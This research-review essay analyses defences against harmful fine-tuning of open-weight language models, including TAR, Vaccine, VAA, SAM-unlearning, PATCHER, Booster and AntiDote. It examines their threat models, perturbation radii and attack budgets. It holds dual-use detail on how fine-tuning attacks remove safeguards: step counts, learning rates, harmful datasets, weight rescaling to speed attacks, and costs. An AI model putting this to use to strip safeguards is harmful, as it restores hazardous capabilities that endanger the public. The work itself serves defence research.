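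A ball of activation shifts also differs from a ball of weight changes. Vaccine computes a new worst shift for each batch of prompts, while an attacker must use the same weights for every prompt. The same weight change can cause a large shift on one prompt and a small one on another. The radii of 2 for Vaccine and 3 for T-Vaccine in these comparisons measure activation shifts, so they are in different units from SAM-unlearning's 0.01, which measures weight changes. Neither radius implies a specific limit on how far the weights may move.

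### How far does fine-tuning move the weights?

A defender who takes the ball literally needs a radius at least as large as the distance an attack can cover. The optimizer makes this distance easy to estimate. Adam, a common choice for fine-tuning language models, divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The size largely cancels out, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If all $N$ weights keep moving in the same direction for $T$ steps, the total distance is

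$$\|\delta\|\approx\sqrt{N}\,\eta\,T$$

Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks of 3,375 steps, the slowest with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula gives an upper estimate of about 3,000 for how far an attack of this length could move the model if it trained every weight at that rate throughout. The estimate does not describe their own models, because they used LoRA and a learning rate that rose and then fell. With their schedule, full fine-tuning could cover about 1,500. Weights also change direction during training, and if each weight's direction were random at every step, most of the movement would cancel.

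| Change to a model with 8 billion weights | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Radius used for SAM-unlearning | 0.01 |
| Default radius of the original SAM | 0.05 |
| One Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| 3,375 such steps in random directions | 52 |
| 3,375 such steps in a constant direction | 3,000 |

A single step is about 90 times as long as SAM-unlearning's radius. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because most of the 8 billion weights may have little effect on the safeguard, and moving them adds length without doing much damage. But even if only one weight mattered, moving it steadily for 3,375 steps would change it by 0.034, which is enough to leave the ball.

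Choosing a larger radius doesn't solve the problem. Fan and colleagues tried a radius of 0.1 on a model that was meant to forget the Harry Potter books. Before any attack, the model had forgotten them as completely as with a radius of 0.01, but its score on material it should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9. After an attack, it reproduced less of the text word for word than the model with the smaller radius, but correctly answered slightly more questions about the books.

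No training method can protect a model against weight changes large enough to restore the model it was trained from. Fan and colleagues made their WMDP models by training an ordinary model with 7 billion weights for 125 steps, at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. If their optimizer moved the weights as Adam does, the original model, with its hazardous knowledge intact, is at most about 105 from the released model. A ball of radius 105 around the released model would therefore contain the original, so no defence can make every model in that ball safe. Refusal training has the same limit, because the model from before the training is always a finite distance away.

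A ball includes every point within its radius, whether or not an attacker could find it. A point that fine-tuning reaches in ten steps counts the same as an equally distant point that no realistic attack would reach. A ball large enough to cover long attacks includes so many harmful models that the defender's problem has no solution, and shrinking it until the problem is workable excludes even short attacks.

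### The same model at two distances

Another problem with distance is that it depends on how the weights represent the model's behaviour. Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $f(x)=abx$. Suppose that any model with $ab=1$ is harmful and that the defender releases $(a,b)=(0,s)$. The output is then zero for every input and every value of $s$.

At $s=1$, the nearest harmful weights are about (0.72, 1.38), at a distance of 0.82. At $s=100$, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.01 is enough to make the weights harmful, so the distance is at most 0.01. The worst change within a radius of 0.5 raises $ab$ to 0.55 at $s=1$ and to about 50 at $s=100$, although nobody could tell the two releases apart by using them.

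Neither distance determines how long an attack takes. With harmful loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the gradient at the release is $(-s,0)$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $1/s^2$ moves $a$ to $1/s$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so $ab$ becomes 1. An attacker who picks this rate needs one step whether $s$ is 1 or 100. If the learning rate were fixed at 0.0001, the attack would still take one step at $s=100$ but thousands at $s=1$. The greater distance at $s=1$ therefore protects only against attackers who can't adjust their learning rate.

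The gradient's length at release is $s$, so a defender can also make this model look as flat as they like by choosing a small $s$. That adds no lasting protection, because before training starts the attacker can multiply $b$ by any nonzero number and divide $a$ by the same number without changing the output. This is called a reparameterization, and it is possible in language models too. In an attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens, two of the matrices act one after the other with only a weighted average in between. Doubling one and halving the other changes the weights a great deal without changing the output.

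### Where small changes are the real threat

Some changes to a model's weights really are small, and a bounded set is the right way to describe them. Quantization, for example, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.001 apart, no weight moves by more than 0.0005. The uncertainty set is then a box, with a separate limit for each weight. Across 8 billion weights, the rounding errors could have a combined Euclidean length of up to about 45, but there is no reason to expect them to line up with the gradient.

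Bounded sets also allow proofs. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, study feed-forward classifiers, networks that pass an input through a series of layers and choose the class with the highest score. Suppose each weight in the last layer can change by at most $\epsilon$, and let $z$ be the vector of activations that enter that layer. The difference between any two class scores then changes by at most

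$$2\epsilon\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations' absolute values. If that sum is 50 and the top class leads by 2, no change of less than 0.02 per weight can alter the decision. This holds for the worst combination of changes, so it covers a saboteur as well as rounding errors.

For a change in an earlier layer, the bound also includes a factor for each layer in between, equal to the largest sum of absolute weights in any of that layer's rows. For a row of 4,096 weights with an average absolute value of 0.02, that sum is about 82. A few such layers make the guaranteed range extremely narrow, so this kind of bound is more useful for small networks than for large language models. Besides quantization, Tsai and colleagues mention hardware faults, including deliberate ones in which an attacker changes a model's weights by flipping bits in a device's memory.

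Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a safeguard by accident. A customer who trains a model on harmless data moves the weights a long way, but isn't looking for the most damaging direction. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on sentiment data with no harmful examples, the harmful score was 23.1% with ordinary safety training and 12.4% with VAA, which trains against weight changes inside the ball. That training gives no guarantee for changes this large, but it roughly halved the harmful score.

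These methods also have the advantage of needing relatively little computation and memory. Vaccine raised the time for one training step on a 7-billion-weight model from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. VAA takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, because it introduces the perturbations gradually. T-Vaccine needed 23.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, while Liu and colleagues measured 45.5 gigabytes for the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, which simulates attacks during training.

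### Does a flat neighbourhood slow longer attacks?

Defenders can use the ball for training and judge the result by real attacks, since a defense can withstand far more than the set of changes used to choose it. Fan and colleagues found support for this view when they compared three versions of NPO: one without perturbations, one that averages over random weight changes, and one with SAM. The table gives error rates on the hazardous-knowledge test, where guessing among four answers would give 75%.

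| Training | Before attack | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 74% | 57% | 37% | 37% |
| Random changes | 74% | 65% | 42% | 41% |
| Worst change (SAM) | 74% | 70% | 59% | 45% |

SAM did best against every attack, but it lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by two percentage points. It also did better than unprotected unlearning when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated news, mathematics or film-review data. Random changes helped against every attack too, but less than SAM. Against the shortest attack, they raised the error rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for SAM. When the attacker repeated the same examples three times, they raised it by 5 points, compared with 22 for SAM. If the attacks used Adam with a typical learning rate, they all moved the weights well outside the ball.

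The extra protection plausibly comes from SAM's penalty on the gradient. To first order, SAM adds $\rho\,\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss, which penalizes a large gradient at the released weights. An attacker who pushes the same loss in the opposite direction then has a smaller gradient to follow. One plain gradient step changes the loss by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient, so halving the gradient cuts the step's progress to a quarter. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient. Its progress per step is about $\eta$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so halving the gradient only halves the progress. Flatness therefore slows both kinds of attack at first, but it slows Adam less.

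Whether the delay lasts depends on how the gradient changes along the attacker's path, but the training objective controls the gradient only near the released weights. Fan and colleagues find that the loss around their models is much smoother with SAM, but they plot it along two random directions, which an attacker has no reason to follow. Their attacks on the hazardous-knowledge models were also short, with at most 60 gradient steps (three passes over 20 examples or one pass over 60).

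The VAA tests ran longer, with five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of eight, or 625 steps. Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, so by the formula above the model could have moved a distance of up to about 1,600. VAA's harmful score rose from 14.6% after one pass to 20.0% after five, while the score for ordinary safety training rose from 27.7% to 32.9%. VAA kept nearly all of its advantage, which is good evidence that training in a small neighbourhood can help at much greater distances.

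But only a tenth of the examples in that attack were harmful. Chen et al., like Huang et al. and Liu et al., considered a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, where a largely harmful dataset would attract attention. Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 7.6 percentage points when 1% of the data was harmful to 3.4 when 20% was. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train on harmful data alone. Zloczower et al. did this, and their attacks eventually made every defended model they tested more harmful, including those trained with Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning.

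## Is a short simulated training run the right attacker?

A defender can simulate fine-tuning attacks and train the model to withstand them, instead of defending against every nearby model. The simulated attacks include only changes that training can produce, and each one starts from the model's current weights, so the set of attacks changes when the model does. But the defender has to choose the attacker's data, learning rate and number of steps in advance.

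### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is no easier than starting from scratch. The attacker may choose any fine-tuning procedure $f$ from a set $\mathcal F$ and has $n$ examples of the harmful task, $D_n$. If $M$ measures performance on that task and $\theta^r$ is a set of random weights, the attacker's gain from having the released weights $\theta$ is

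$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big)\;-\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

The defence succeeds if this difference is zero or negative.

The defender cannot train against every procedure in $\mathcal F$, so Henderson and colleagues use a smaller set of ordinary fine-tuning runs instead. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and measures the harmful loss after each one. It then changes the original weights to raise those losses while keeping the loss on a desired task low. Training also improves the simulated attacker by tuning its learning rate and the starting point of its output layer.

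A model can get a very high loss on a yes-or-no task by always giving the wrong answer, but an attacker would then only have to reverse the answers. MLAC therefore corrects for such reversals before measuring the loss.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The defended model had to identify each person's profession but not their gender, and Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to identify. The attacker had 50 attempts to find good settings and could train for up to 1,000 steps. A model defended with only 16 simulated steps gave the attacker almost no advantage over starting from random weights. An older method, which removes gender information from the current weights without simulating any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect once the attacker had trained the model. Simulating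 the attack therefore made a difference, but the experiment covered only one narrow task, and the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's.

### How TAR trains against attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues built on this work to protect large language models. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins by adding an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, they train the model so that hazardous text produces activations that match random vectors, while the model continues to predict ordinary text well. This initial safeguard doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. The second phase of training is meant to provide the resistance, and repeats the following steps 750 times:

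1. Choose an attack from a prepared list and apply it to a copy of the current model for 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. At regular points along the run, such as every fourth step, compute a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Estimate how the original weights should change to lower those losses.
4. Combine this with the gradient of a retain loss, which protects general capability, and update the original weights.

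Measuring at every fourth step turns one 64-step run into 16 attacks of different lengths with little extra compute. For biosecurity, the list contained six attacks, which combined three ways of choosing the training data with two learning rates. All six trained every weight in the model.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

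where $A_{\text{train}}$ is the list of simulated attacks, $\mathbb E$ is the average over attacks drawn from it, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and capability. The retain loss applies to the model before the attack. It combines the usual loss on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from those of the initially safeguarded model.

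#### The straight-through approximation

The third step is the most difficult. Write the attacked weights as $\theta'=\theta+\delta(\theta)$, where $\delta(\theta)$ is the change that the attack makes. Changing the released weights also changes $\delta$, because every step of the attack depends on the weights before it. Tracking this effect exactly requires second derivatives of the loss along the whole run, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats $\delta$ as a constant instead:

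$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}\big(\theta+\delta(\theta)\big)\approx\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

This is a straight-through approximation. The defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

The straight-through gradient ignores that the attack undoes part of the defender's change. In the single-weight model from the first section, 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 remove about 90% of the distance to the harmful target, so if the defender moves the released weight by 1, the attacked weight moves by only about 0.1. The straight-through gradient assumes that it moves by 1, which overstates the defender's influence about tenfold. With one weight, the gradient's direction is still right, but in a large model an attack can undo some of the defender's changes more than others, so the direction can be wrong too.

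#### Why entropy worked better

MLAC's tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. For a language model, the attacker's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximize this loss, it rose sharply at the start of the simulated run but stayed low at later steps, so the attacker only had to train past the first few steps.

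They got better results by maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible tokens:

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which gives a maximum of about 11.76 nats for Llama 3's 128,256-token vocabulary. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

A plausible reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy and still be confident. Suppose it gives the true token a probability of one in a million and nearly all the rest to a single wrong token. Its cross-entropy is 13.8, higher than if it were guessing at random, but its entropy is close to zero. If its errors are consistent, a few training steps may correct them, much as the attacker on the yes-or-no task could reverse the answers. A model with maximum entropy has no such pattern to reverse. Cross-entropy also has no upper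 limit, which can make training unstable, but instability can't be the whole explanation because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison.

### What TAR achieved in 2024

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version, most of them different from the six used in training, and repeated each with three random seeds. Attacks lasted 500 steps by default. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and on general-knowledge questions about other subjects. Guessing gives 25% on both.

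| Training | General knowledge before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard hid the knowledge but did little to stop an attacker from recovering it. Nearly all the resistance came from the simulated attacks. No earlier defence in the main comparison kept mean accuracy below 61%. A version of MLAC that Tamirisa and colleagues adapted for language models lowered it to 50.6%, but general accuracy was only 49.1%. TAR also kept accuracy close to guessing in chemistry (27.1%) and cybersecurity (28.6%).

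Making the model robust caused a large loss of general accuracy, 12.6 percentage points in the biosecurity experiment. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ set to 1 instead of 4, general accuracy was 62.5% and mean biosecurity accuracy after attack was 39.9%. Raising the weight to 4 lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points and mean biosecurity accuracy after attack by 4.7 points.

TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. For this task, its tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Across five attacks, the model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, it scored 6.3 on a conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

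The biosecurity mean of 35.2% also doesn't show how well the best attack did. If six attacks had recovered all the knowledge and the other twenty none, the mean would have been 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues report results near guessing for most attacks, but found that resistance varied when the attacker used LoRA or some unfamiliar learning rates. These exceptions matter more than the mean, because the attacker chooses the method.

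### Does protection outlast the simulated run?

The 500-step attacks were almost eight times as long as the simulated ones, so TAR's protection extended beyond the steps it had trained on. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed above 7 throughout. On a model protected by an earlier unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level where hazardous knowledge returns.

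Longer simulated runs gave longer protection. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. In every version, the attacker's loss stayed high for a period, and this plateau was higher and longer when the simulated run was longer. With 64-step runs, the plateau held for 500 steps in all five repeats, each with the data in a different order, but the results varied after that. Other researchers disputed how reliable the protection was.

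These results are good evidence that simulated training can slow longer attacks of a similar kind, but they don't show where the protection ends. TAR's objective measures the loss only up to step 64, so a collapse at step 65 would not change the objective. The plateau has to come from some regularity in how the model responds to training, and the defender can only find out how long it lasts by running longer attacks.

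Extending the simulated run also takes much more compute than extending the real attack. TAR carries out 750 simulated runs, or 48,000 attack steps in total. Making each run one step longer adds 750 steps to the defender's training, whereas an attacker can extend the real attack by the same amount with a single step.

#### Reusing an attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reduces this computation. PATCHER runs a 300-step attack, records the total change to the weights, and reuses that change during the next 1,000 defensive updates. These updates train the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the change added to its weights. Over 15 rounds, PATCHER uses 4,500 attack steps, and lengthening the simulated attack by one step adds 15 steps to that total. In one test, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, while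 ordinary safety training took one hour.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer longer simulated attacks. Suppose the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, the real one has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, and both use plain gradient steps on the same data. If the simulated attack is no longer than the real one, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

$$\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

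for a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$. Here $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits the length of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first is the error of the straight-through approximation, which remains even when the lengths are equal.

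The defender's update is certain to help only if the relative error is below 1 and the update is small enough. In the single-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and attacks of equal length, the error exceeds 1 from the seventh step onwards. Language models use far smaller learning rates, but we still can't assume that the error stays below 1 for hundreds of steps. The bound explains why longer simulated attacks should help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

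In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. The paper suggests that differences between the simulated and real training data may limit further improvement. Reusing a recorded attack for longer also weakened the protection. The attacked model complied with 8.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, when PATCHER replaced its recorded attack every 200 updates, and with 18.2% when it did so every 1,000 updates.

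#### A single harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, shorten the simulated attack to one step. Their objective adds a penalty to the ordinary safety loss $f$:

$$\min_\theta\ f(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the harmful loss and $\alpha$ is the step length. The penalty measures how much one harmful step would lower the harmful loss, so training favours weights from which an attacker progresses slowly at first. Like TAR, Booster avoids second derivatives by treating the attack's change to the weights as a constant.

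For a small $\alpha$, the quantity in brackets is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$. Booster's simulated step is therefore also the most damaging change in a small ball, and the penalty flattens the harmful loss near the released weights. Simulating a single step keeps compute low, at three gradient computations per update, but leaves the same uncertainty about longer attacks as the ball does. Huang and colleagues designed Booster, like Vaccine, for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and they report average harmful scores up to 17.26% lower than Vaccine's.

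### Can a defender list the attacks?

Length is only one of the attacker's choices. TAR covers the others by adding examples to the attacks it trains against. An attack that combined hazardous and ordinary text in separate phases had broken earlier versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to training. Mean biosecurity accuracy after two 500-step attacks of the same type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the mean over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

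The two attacks that the addition targeted account for less than a quarter of the overall improvement, and the other 24 results fell by about 8 percentage points on average. The simulated version also presented ordinary text before hazardous text, while the real attacks used the opposite order. One added example can therefore protect against a wider group of related attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues found a weakness and fixed it, which is one round of the adversarial approach from robust optimization. They did not have the exact search that a planner would use to decide when to stop, so an attacker might still find another weakness.

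A defender also can't assume that simulating an attack that looks stronger will cover one that looks weaker. LoRA can produce only some of the weight changes that full fine-tuning can, yet training against full fine-tuning did not reliably protect TAR from LoRA attacks. The same is true of attacks with small learning rates. TAR's simulated attacks used rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004, and the only other rate in the tests was 0.000002. With Adam, 500 steps at that rate can move each weight by about 0.001, less than the 0.0013 possible in 64 steps at the lower simulated rate. A threat model that included every weight change up to that size would include both attacks, but a list of simulated runs covers only those runs and any others that happen to behave similarly.

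PATCHER trains against a single type of attack, and its protection can vary with the collection from which attackers draw their harmful examples. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that models complied with after 2,000 attack steps using examples from different collections.

| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used for the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
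| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER nearly lost its advantage with the Toxic-DPO examples but kept more of it on two other sets of harmful prompts. The optimizer also mattered. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports an overall compliance rate of 4.0% after an attack with the optimizer Muon, but 44.9% with RMSProp, and recommends adding more learning rates and optimizers to the simulated attacks. Each addition would increase the compute needed for training. A defender who covers two optimizers and two datasets separately has also not tested every combination, and these choices can interact.

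#### Letting a network generate the attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the list with a second neural network that learns to attack the model. This hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces a LoRA patch. The two networks train in turns. The hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers, and the model then learns to prefer refusals despite the patches. A separate part of the training, done with no patch attached, preserves the model's general capability.

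Generating a patch takes much less compute than fine-tuning a copy of the model. The defender can also compute gradients through the hypernetwork, so doesn't need the straight-through approximation. Because the hypernetwork keeps learning as the model improves, it can find weaknesses that nobody had listed.

Sanyal and colleagues describe their attacker as having no fixed algorithm or budget, but their training covers only the patches that the hypernetwork learns to produce. Full fine-tuning can make changes that no low-rank patch can. The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because it can make a new change for every prompt, like the attacker in Vaccine.

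AntiDote's main fine-tuning tests used data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacked model's harmful score was 5.9% with AntiDote, 8.8% with Booster and 38.1% with ordinary safety training. These are strong results for an attack with mostly harmless data, but they are weak evidence about an unlimited attacker, who could train on harmful examples alone.

### Making harmful training destroy capability

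A defender can also let the attacker teach the model harmful behaviour but make the result useless. *CTRAP* (2025) does this by simulating a single step of harmful fine-tuning and training the model to answer general conversation with a fixed error token after that step, as Zloczower and colleagues explain. In CTRAP's own tests, fine-tuning on purely harmful data lowered the harmful loss but raised a measure of the model's collapse. Harmless data left both stable, and mixing harmful and harmless data slowed both the harmful learning and the collapse. CTRAP simulates an attacker whose first step closely resembles the defender's, and the protection depends on later steps continuing to cause the same damage.

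*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces SEAM, which links harm and capability without simulating an attack. Let $g_h$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss. A small step that lowers the harmful loss changes the capability loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_h^\top g_c$$

SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss to point in opposite directions. Their inner product $g_h^\top g_c$ is then negative, so the capability loss rises as the harmful loss falls. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the harmful loss at release, so that an attacker has to reduce it by more.

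The simulated attacker follows the gradient of the harmful loss and does little to protect the model's other abilities. No small step can lower both the harmful loss and the capability loss if their gradients are exactly opposed, but if they are only nearly opposed, some direction still lowers the harmful loss without raising the capability loss at first. The gradients also change as the weights move. The paper tests several attacks adapted to the defence, but leaves attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving capability to future research.

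SDD, a third method, builds the link into the training data. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant harmless text. An attacker who wants harmful answers has to train this behavior away, and SDD is designed so that doing so damages the model's general ability to follow instructions. The assumed attacker fine-tunes on pairs of harmful requests and answers, without enough ordinary instruction data to repair the damage.

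All three methods depend on the attacker caring about general capability. An attacker who wants help with one narrow task may accept a model that has become worse at everything else, as long as it can still do that task. Zloczower and colleagues also found that CTRAP and SDD did not keep harmfulness at its original level when the attacker continued training.

TAR sometimes has a similar effect, even though this isn't part of its training objective. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed after an attack, general accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful. Harmless fine-tuning can still work. Training the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But a legitimate user whose data accidentally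 includes restricted material could end up with a badly damaged model.

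## How large a budget should the attacker be given?

The same safeguard can count as a success or a failure depending on the budget the threat model allows. Training against small weight changes or a 64-step simulated attack prepares a model for an attacker who stops early, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep going. Testers also have to stop at some point. The main results for TAR, for example, come from attacks of 500 steps.

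### What happens when the attacker keeps training?

Zloczower and colleagues, in a paper previously titled *One Step to the Side*, varied only the length of an attack. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr.

They then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, with no harmless data mixed in. Each run made three passes over the examples in batches of eight, or 3,375 steps. They used three peak learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models. They also ran 12 attacks on the undefended originals for comparison.

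They saved each model at 21 points, close together at the start and further apart later. At each point, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to the person asking. A set of 600 multiple-choice questions measured the model's remaining capability.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. It usually rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model reached 0.528. Results at that learning rate varied more on other models.

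| Defence and model | Harmfulness after attack | Capability before attack | Capability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA withstood the attack on Zephyr at all three learning rates. But before the attack began, the defence had already lowered the model's capability, measured as accuracy, by over a third, from 0.664 to 0.425. A developer might not want to release such a model.

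On Qwen3, the harmfulness of the model defended with VAA reached 0.363, then fell to 0.241 with further training as its capability dropped to about the level of guessing. An attacker who tests the model during training can avoid this by keeping the best version, so a larger budget never puts them at a disadvantage. Testers should therefore report results for the most harmful version that is still capable, which may not be the last one.

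Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run, so small differences between defences mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain 72 increases out of 72, although some were slight. They also used a single dataset and loss function and did not adapt the attack to each defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Other limits make the results less general. The experiment left out TAR and every defence that works by removing harmful information. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous knowledge but was tested here on suppressing harmful answers. The learning rate rose slowly over the first 337 steps, so the early checkpoints probably understate what an attack planned to be short could do. VAA might also still fail on Zephyr in an attack longer than the 3,375 steps tested.

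### The same attack in six units

A run of 3,375 steps is more than 50 times as long as the attacks that TAR simulates. Casper and colleagues note that an attacker's budget can also be measured in tokens, computation or effort, and they count this variety among the unsolved problems in testing for tampering.

The table expresses one of these runs in six units. It assumes 200 tokens per example, a model with 8 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

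| Unit | One run | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 3,375 | Text per step, learning rate, failed attempts |
| Distinct examples | 9,000 | Repetition, difficulty of obtaining them |
| Tokens | 5.4 million | Size of the model |
| Operations | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | Data collection, skilled work |
| Price of computing | 54 cents | Data collection, skilled work, later price changes |
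| Share of pretraining | 0.000036% | Whether a given attacker can afford it |

A step can contain any amount of text. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. That is 30,000 tokens per step, compared with about 1,600 here. Those attacks had three times as many steps but processed about 56 times as much text.

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on how the weights represent the model. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model on questions about hazardous biology, and it took a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on those questions. When they first rescaled some of the model's attention matrices without changing its outputs, the same attack took 225 steps. An attacker can instead rescale the matrices to speed up an attack. This takes one pass over the matrices and no training, so the step count doesn't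 include it. Rosati and colleagues therefore say that a claim about total computation must separately state how much this preparation uses.

Counting examples shows how little data some attacks need. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that used ten examples to weaken a model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. But the count leaves out how many times the attacker trains on each example. In Fan and colleagues' tests of SAM-unlearning, one pass over 60 examples restored more knowledge than three passes over 20, although both took 60 steps.

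A limit on the number of examples hinders an attacker only if examples are hard to get. Examples for attacks on refusals are not hard to get because, as Tse and colleagues point out, an attacker can have the safeguarded model write them. Data containing specialized hazardous knowledge may be harder to get, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

Computation takes the size of the model into account. Training requires about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. One run therefore takes about

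$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(27{,}000\times200)\approx2.6\times10^{17}$$

operations, where 27,000 is three passes over 9,000 examples. LoRA saves up to a third of this, because the frozen weights don't need gradients of their own.

A limit such as "500 steps" normally applies to a single run and doesn't restrict the number of runs, but attackers can make several attempts. An attacker who can try 50 settings for 500 steps each is much stronger than one who gets a single try.

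Money is the only one of these units that can cover data, labour and computation together. But the 54 cents in the table pays only for the processor, and that price will change after release.

### How does this compare with pretraining?

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly three million times as many as the attack. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it would be the same for a larger model pretrained on the same amount of text, although pretraining and the attack would each take more operations.

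At the assumed price, pretraining compute costs about $1.5 million. One percent of that, $15,000, would pay for about 28,000 runs, enough to try every combination of ten learning rates, ten optimizers and 28 datasets with ten random seeds each. Spending the same amount on a single pass over new data would require 750 million examples, probably far more than the attacker could get.

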